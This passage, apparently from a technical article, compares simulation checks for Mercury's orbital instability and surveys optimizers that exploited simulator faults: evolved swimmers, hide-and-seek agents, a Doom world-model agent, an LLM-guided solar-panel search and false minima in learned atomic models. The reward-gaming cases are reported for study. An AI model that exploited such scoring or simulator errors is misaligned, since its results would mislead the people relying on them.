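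A fixed step of 3.16 days was good enough, even though the rule requires a 6-hour step near a collision with Venus. Abbot and colleagues explain that most runs in which Mercury's eccentricity stays above 0.4 for long end in instability anyway. To count them correctly, the integrator has to be accurate only up to about that point, where the rule allows a step of 2.2 days. The result does not extend to what happens afterwards, such as whether Mercury hits Venus or the Sun.

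### What the checks can miss

A shorter step is the simplest check, but agreement between two step sizes can be misleading. Zeebe (2015), in *Dynamic stability of the Solar System*, started runs of 500 million years with Mercury at an eccentricity of 0.53 and counted how many saw it rise further. It rose in 37 of 40 runs with Jacobi coordinates, but in only 21 of 40 when the same program used positions measured from the Sun. Making the step eight times shorter in the Sun-centred version reduced its energy error about a hundredfold but changed the count only to 22. A user who tried only that version would have concluded that the result no longer depended on the step.

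MERCURY, which Batygin and Laughlin used, also uses Sun-centred positions, and in Zeebe's tests it gave 17 out of 40. This suggests that MERCURY makes instability too rare at high eccentricity, which would not undermine Batygin and Laughlin's discovery of unstable paths. In runs starting from today's orbits, however, Mercury's eccentricity rose above 0.4 in 11 out of 40 with MERCURY, compared with 5 with the Jacobi version.

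Zeebe used the Bulirsch–Stoer method to decide between the two kinds of coordinates. The method was too slow for the full problem, so he simulated the Sun and five planets for 12 million years without relativity. The Bulirsch–Stoer results resembled those from Jacobi coordinates with a step of 36 minutes. With the same step, Sun-centred coordinates instead produced a decline in Mercury's eccentricity in all 40 runs. Zeebe attributed this to the way symplectic programs handle the coordinates. But any correct method should approach the true motion as its step shrinks, so a programming or rounding error is also possible. Neighbouring runs also took 8 to 10 million years to become unrelated, which left the 40 runs little time to become independent samples.

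Batygin and Laughlin checked the 150-metre search with a Bulirsch–Stoer integrator, starting at 778 million years from positions that the symplectic program had produced. The test confirms that those positions lead to instability under Newton's laws, but it cannot show whether numerical errors helped Mercury reach them. Repeating the whole history with the second integrator would not settle this either, because chaos would soon separate the two runs even if both were accurate. The later studies therefore compared probabilities instead of individual paths.

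Conserved quantities are the weakest of these checks on an elongated orbit. As Hernandez and colleagues note, the energy of a two-body orbit does not depend on its eccentricity, so a program can conserve energy well and still get the eccentricity wrong. Mercury also accounts for only about 0.2% of the planets' orbital energy, so even a large relative error in its orbit barely changes the total.

One of Zeebe's runs shows how this can hide a failure. With a step of 6 hours, the symplectic program suddenly shrank Mercury's orbit to about 0.3869 AU during close encounters with Venus, while Bulirsch–Stoer kept it steady near its usual 0.3871. The relative error in total energy was still below 10⁻⁸, the limit that Batygin and Laughlin had set. Mercury's energy alone would have changed by roughly a millionth of the total, so most of that energy must have gone to another planet, presumably Venus.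 In four more of the ten unstable runs, the symplectic path had also gone wrong while the energy error was below 10⁻⁸. Zeebe warned that if a program shortened the step just afterwards, the user would probably never notice the error.

Total angular momentum is an even poorer guide to whether the time step is short enough. Every move of the Wisdom–Holman map conserves it exactly, as Verlet's method does, so it stays constant apart from round-off, however long the step is. It can still reveal other faults. Zeebe noticed a slow loss of angular momentum in one version of MERCURY and traced it to the program's approximations for sines and cosines.

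These limits leave some doubt about Laskar and Gastineau's collisions with Earth. Their simulations used a symplectic integrator throughout. Zeebe pointed out that the inner solar system became unstable only after Mercury's eccentricity had passed 0.9 and the energy error had exceeded 2 × 10⁻⁸, and he asked whether the program had failed to resolve Mercury's closest approaches. None of his own 1,600 runs brought another planet close to Earth, but that is weak evidence against such collisions. If one run in 2,501 destabilizes Earth's orbit, a set of 1,600 runs would include no such case about half the time.

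## Optimizers that found and used simulator errors

Astronomers who searched for Mercury's instability worried that they might be selecting numerical errors. Other searches have done so, because an error raised the score they were trying to increase. DeepMind (2020) had collected around 60 examples of what it calls specification gaming, in which a program meets a goal as written but not as intended. In many such cases, the score rewards the wrong thing. This section covers cases in which the simulator computed the motion or the energy wrongly.

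### Twitching swimmers and vibrating robots

The best-known case, and one of the oldest, comes from Karl Sims, a computer-graphics researcher who in the early 1990s evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks. His program simulated each creature for about ten seconds, scored its movement, and bred the next generation from the highest scorers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of this and similar experiments. Some of Sims's creatures scored well on land by growing tall and falling over. The physics was correct in that case, but the score was badly chosen. The swimmers, however, benefited from an error in the integrator.

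Sims's first simulator used a simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary movements. But evolution then produced swimmers that twitched small body parts very quickly, gained energy from the accumulated numerical errors, and shot through the water at impossible speeds. Sims still offers a video of such outtakes in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*.

Lehman and colleagues don't explain why small, fast parts worked best, but explicit Euler could produce the effect. At every step, an oscillating part's energy grows by a fraction (hω)², where h is the time step and ω is the part's angular frequency, so faster parts gain far more. With a step of 10 milliseconds, for example, a part that swings freely once every two seconds gains about 10% per second, which the drag of the water can easily absorb. If it swings five times a second, its energy grows more than ten-thousandfold per second.

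The drag is the other possible source. If water slows a part at the rate γ, Euler's method with time step h multiplies its velocity by 1 − hγ at each step. When hγ exceeds 2, the velocity changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. Drag depends on a part's surface area and inertia on its volume, so γ is larger for smaller parts, which become unstable first.

The symplectic version of Euler's method, which updates the position with the new velocity, would have prevented the first kind of gain with no extra computation. It would not have prevented the second, because it handles drag in the same way as the ordinary version. The symplectic guarantee also does not apply to a swimmer because its muscles add energy from outside the system. Even in a correct simulation the swimmer's total energy changes, so to detect an energy error we would have to compare that change with the work done by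 the muscles and the energy lost to the water.

Sims's published simulator used a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method that adjusted its step size based on estimated error. This method is not symplectic, but it took one to five steps per thirtieth of a second, so a ten-second test needed at most about 1,500 steps and slow energy drift had little time to matter. Sims still warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any energy leak, even one caused by round-off.

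He had also found an error in the collision code that no integrator could have fixed. Jumping creatures triggered it by knocking two of their own corners together in a certain way, which threw them into the air.

In a later experiment from the same collection, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it estimated to be more stable. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, making the step so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program pushed them out with a corrective force, which added energy that had no physical source, and the robots vibrated quickly across the ground. Cheney's group increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed how the simulator calculated the step.

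This simulator lacked a small, fixed step, but a large fixed step would not have been enough. For example, a weight might move at constant speed into a floor that acts as a stiff spring, simulated by leapfrog with about nine steps per period of that spring. Leapfrog is symplectic and the step is fixed, but the force is not smooth because it switches on at the surface. The weight's energy after the bounce depends on its depth at the first step inside the floor. By direct calculation, it leaves with between 11% less and 13% more energy than it arrived with. The average over all depths is a gain of 0.5%. An ordinary simulation would therefore heat slowly, but a search that could adjust a robot's timing might gain 13% at every bounce. Halving the step would make the range about four times narrower.

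### Agents trained in physics engines

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In 2020 Bowen Baker and colleagues published a study of agents that played hide-and-seek among movable boxes, walls and ramps, simulated in MuJoCo, a physics engine popular in robotics research. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, describe how the agents came to depend on faults in the simulation.

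In OpenAI's hide-and-seek simulation, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were not on the ground. This error was in the physical model, so exact integration would not have prevented it. The hiders learned to exploit an error in how the simulator handled contacts. They pushed ramps into a corner at an angle that forced them through the wall, where the seekers couldn't use them.

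In an earlier version with no outer walls, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever, which required no error in the simulated physics. To stop this, Baker's team added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the play area.

In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) automatically tuned the settings of a learning program. The tuned program broke the simulation on HalfCheetah, a MuJoCo benchmark in which a simplified animal learns to run. In a commentary for Interconnects, *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, one of the researchers calls this simulator exploitation and links it to over-optimization, but doesn't trace it to the integrator, the contacts or any other component. The case shows that stronger optimization can expose a fault, but not whether a symplectic method would have removed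 it.

Similar behaviour still occurs in robot training. *LoComposition* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that learns to cross rough terrain while using little energy. When the researchers removed the constraints that represent the robot's operating limits, it still made progress in simulation, but with motions that the real machine could not safely perform. Keeping the constraints prevents such motions. The problem was an incomplete description of the robot, and there is no evidence that the integrator contributed.

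Contact errors can also be large when no optimizer benefits from them. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, studied robot benchmarks in which objects flew out of containers after the robot had placed them correctly. In one episode, a can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single 4-millisecond step.

They traced the ejections to the collision code of PhysX, the physics engine. A fixed threshold made the code mishandle small triangles in the thin wall of a basket, so it registered an overlap between the can and the wall when the two were not touching. The median false overlap was 21.5 millimetres. PhysX removes an overlap within one 4-millisecond step, which in this case requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second. With a smaller threshold, the ejections disappeared, and one robot-control model succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes instead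 of 89.

These ejections mostly lowered the robots' scores. On five container tasks, they occurred in 40 of that model's 44 failures. They also occurred in 19 successes, some of which happened because an ejected can may land back in the basket. In a test without a robot, the same engine settings threw the can a median of 1.55 metres, so a search that rewarded throwing distance could have exploited the error.

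Zhou and colleagues' detector relies partly on an energy-related check. When an object speeds up suddenly after a contact, the detector compares its speed with the speed it could have gained by falling. It flags the event if the object exceeds 1.5 times that speed, or 2.25 times the kinetic energy, and the robot's own motion doesn't explain the excess. The detector has to examine every physics step because a video of the flying can doesn't show the single step that launched it.

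### Overflowing numbers and invisible panels

Some searches have exploited the way a simulator stores numbers or divides space, without any error in the time steps. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier, with high scores for gentle forces on the aircraft and pilot. He suspected the simulator when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Lehman and colleagues explain that the evolved software produced forces too large for the computer to store. The stored number rolled over to zero, so the simulator sometimes scored an enormous force as zero.

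In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite the code that generated a structure of triangular solar panels. A simulator traced rays of sunlight at six-minute intervals and scored each structure by the energy it collected in a day.

The first designs seemed about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels hung in mid-air. The fault was in the score, which didn't require panels to have any support, and not in the model of light. The researchers used a coding agent to find the problem and add a check that every panel connects to the ground through shared corners.

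The next search produced stacks of overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre wide. The ray tracer missed some solid surfaces across such tiny gaps, so light passed through panels that should have cast shadows, and several panels collected the same light. Brenner and colleagues had the coding agent and a human expert inspect high-scoring designs, correct the simulator or the score, and run the search again. In later searches, the best design with the same panel area as an earlier human design collected 2.9% more energy than that design, a much smaller gain than the false ones.

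The error in both designs arose because the simulator divided space and light too coarsely for the tiny shapes that the search produced. A symplectic integrator could not have helped, since nothing in the structures moved.

Learned simulators can have errors that are harder to patch. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate part of the video game Doom, then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. Dharna and colleagues recount that the agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting fireballs and extinguished fireballs that had begun to form. These movements have no such effect in the real game, and Ha and Schmidhuber explained that a policy like this usually fails there because it leads the network into situations unlike its training data, where its predictions are wrong.

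### False minima in models of atoms

Chemists face the same problem when they search for stable arrangements of atoms. The search has no time step and works by following the forces toward lower energy. If the approximate energy function has a minimum that the true one lacks, the search can end there.

Lehman and colleagues report an early example in which William Punch and a group of physicists evolved arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find a new low-energy structure similar to a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The physicists had tested their energy model thoroughly, but the search placed all the atoms at the same point, where the model gave a very low energy. After they corrected this, the search found another arrangement that violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

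*How to validate machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2022) calls such low points false minima and explains that an ordinary simulation can also fall into one and have difficulty getting out. How often this happens depends on the false minimum's size and depth.

A force model can be adequate for computing averages and still mislead a search for low-energy structures. *Benchmarking empirical and machine-learned interatomic potentials using phase diagram predictions for Lead* (2026) describes a learned model for which energy minimization often left a few atoms only 1.3 to 1.7 ångströms apart, which is impossibly close. A second minimizer produced these structures less often, and they did not appear in nested sampling, a method that accounts for how much of phase space each arrangement occupies. The study concludes that the holes in the energy function that produce these structures are too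 small to affect the material's thermodynamics.

Other models also have false minima large enough to affect averages. *Global properties of the energy landscape* (2025) reports 20 independent searches for each combination of learned model and molecule. It counts a structure as unphysical if its bonding differs from that of the most stable structure or a hydrogen atom has more than one bond. Every model had unphysical minima. These minima were more of a problem in models trained specifically on data from such searches, so more training data did not necessarily make the energy function smoother.

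Liu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials*, tested how false minima arise in crystals. They compared three general-purpose models, MACE, CHGNet and M3GNet, against a standard quantum-mechanical method. At a true minimum, the energy rises in every direction. If a model instead predicts that the energy curves downwards in some direction, a search can follow that direction to a minimum that doesn't exist.

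They compared the predicted direction of curvature with the reference:

| Agreement between models | Correct when they predicted upward curvature | Correct when they predicted downward curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the three | 55 of 57 | 5 of 56 |
| All three | 15 of 15 | 5 of 14 |

Liu and colleagues took their candidates from the two directions in which each model predicted the lowest curvature, and chose one of their samples to include both signs, so these figures are not error rates for randomly chosen directions. Choosing the lowest predictions tends to select ones that are too low. But a search for new minima favours the same directions, so the test is relevant to how people use these models.

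For a compound of lithium, germanium and sulphur, MACE predicted two stable structures separated by an energy barrier of about 12 millielectronvolts per atom. The reference method gave only one energy minimum there. Liu and colleagues took ten selected minima from the three models and let the reference forces move the atoms. Nine returned to the minimum where the search had started, and the tenth ended slightly further away but with almost the same energy and crystal structure.

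The three models compute forces by differentiating an energy, so Verlet's method could conserve energy very well even while errors in the physical model led the atoms to settle into a structure that doesn't exist.

Comparing several models is a common way to decide where an expensive reference calculation is needed, but it fails when the models share an error. Liu and colleagues recommend a cheaper form of reference calculation. They move the atoms 0.01 ångströms in opposite directions along the suspicious path and compute the reference forces at both positions. If u is the direction of the path, δ is the distance moved and F₊ and F₋ are the two sets of forces, the curvature is approximately

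k = −u·(F₊ − F₋)/2δ

A positive k means the energy really curves upwards. In a new sample of 18 crystals, this test rejected nine of the twelve predicted downward curves and confirmed all six upward ones. It took 36 reference calculations in total, compared with 780 to measure the curvature in every direction.

The test covers only small displacements from a structure. In one case, the energy curved upwards at first, but a larger displacement still led to a genuine new minimum. Liu and colleagues therefore also recommend relaxing the final structure with the reference forces. Their sample included only selected crystals of fixed size and shape. Another model, SevenNet-Omni, did not reproduce any of the three false instabilities they tested it on.

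Some searches already check their final structures. *Accelerating crystal structure search through active learning with neural networks* (2024) describes a search that alternates between exploring with a learned model and computing new reference data, then relaxes the proposed structures with reference forces. For aluminium oxide, some structures that passed were not in a large materials database. A search with a learned model can thus make real discoveries if a different, more accurate calculation provides the final score.

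### Few of these simulators were symplectic

Of these cases, only Sims's swimmers clearly exploited integrator error, and only Cheney's robots exploited the choice of time step. Sims's simulator probably used a non-symplectic method, and Cheney's did not use a fixed time step. None of the accounts describes a search gaining energy in a simulator that met all the conditions of the symplectic guarantee.

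That is weak evidence in favour of symplectic methods, because few of these searches could have tested them. The solar panels and the searches for crystal structures involved no simulated motion. Robots have muscles or motors, friction and contacts, so even a symplectic integrator would not guarantee bounded energy error. The searches for Mercury's instability were closer to a test, since they used symplectic programs and smooth gravitational forces. But their long time steps could produce false chaos, and the astronomers were trying to avoid errors.

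Symplectic integration also requires more computation for robots. A robot arm is harder to swing when stretched out than when folded, so its kinetic energy depends on its position as well as its momentum, and its motion can't be divided into the simple kicks and drifts of Verlet's method. According to MuJoCo's documentation, the simulator describes motion in continuous time partly to avoid the overhead of discrete variational integrators, a family of symplectic methods that must solve an equation at every step for such bodies. MuJoCo instead offers variants of Euler's method and a Runge–Kutta method.

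Some other engines use an integrator that is symplectic for simpler systems. DART's *Numerical Methods Primer* describes a step that updates the velocities, corrects them for contacts and other constraints, and then uses the new velocities to update the positions. Without the corrections, this is the symplectic Euler method for particles whose forces depend only on position. The documentation for featherstone, a software library for jointed bodies, lists both this method and velocity Verlet as symplectic. For a body whose inertia changes with its posture, the simple update rule alone does not justify that label.

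A coarse time step can make energy an unreliable check for simulator faults, even without motors or contacts. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) tests simulators by looking for formulas whose values stay constant during the motion. On Acrobot-v1, a benchmark with two linked pendulums, it can recover the energy formula to within a few parts in 10⁸, but not directly from motion computed with the standard time step of 0.2.

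The collections also cannot show how often optimizers find integrator errors, because both groups chose anecdotes for their surprising results. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, and Dharna and colleagues chose 26. None of these works reports a direct test, which would run the same search in the same simulator with and without a symplectic integrator and compare how much false energy the best designs gained.
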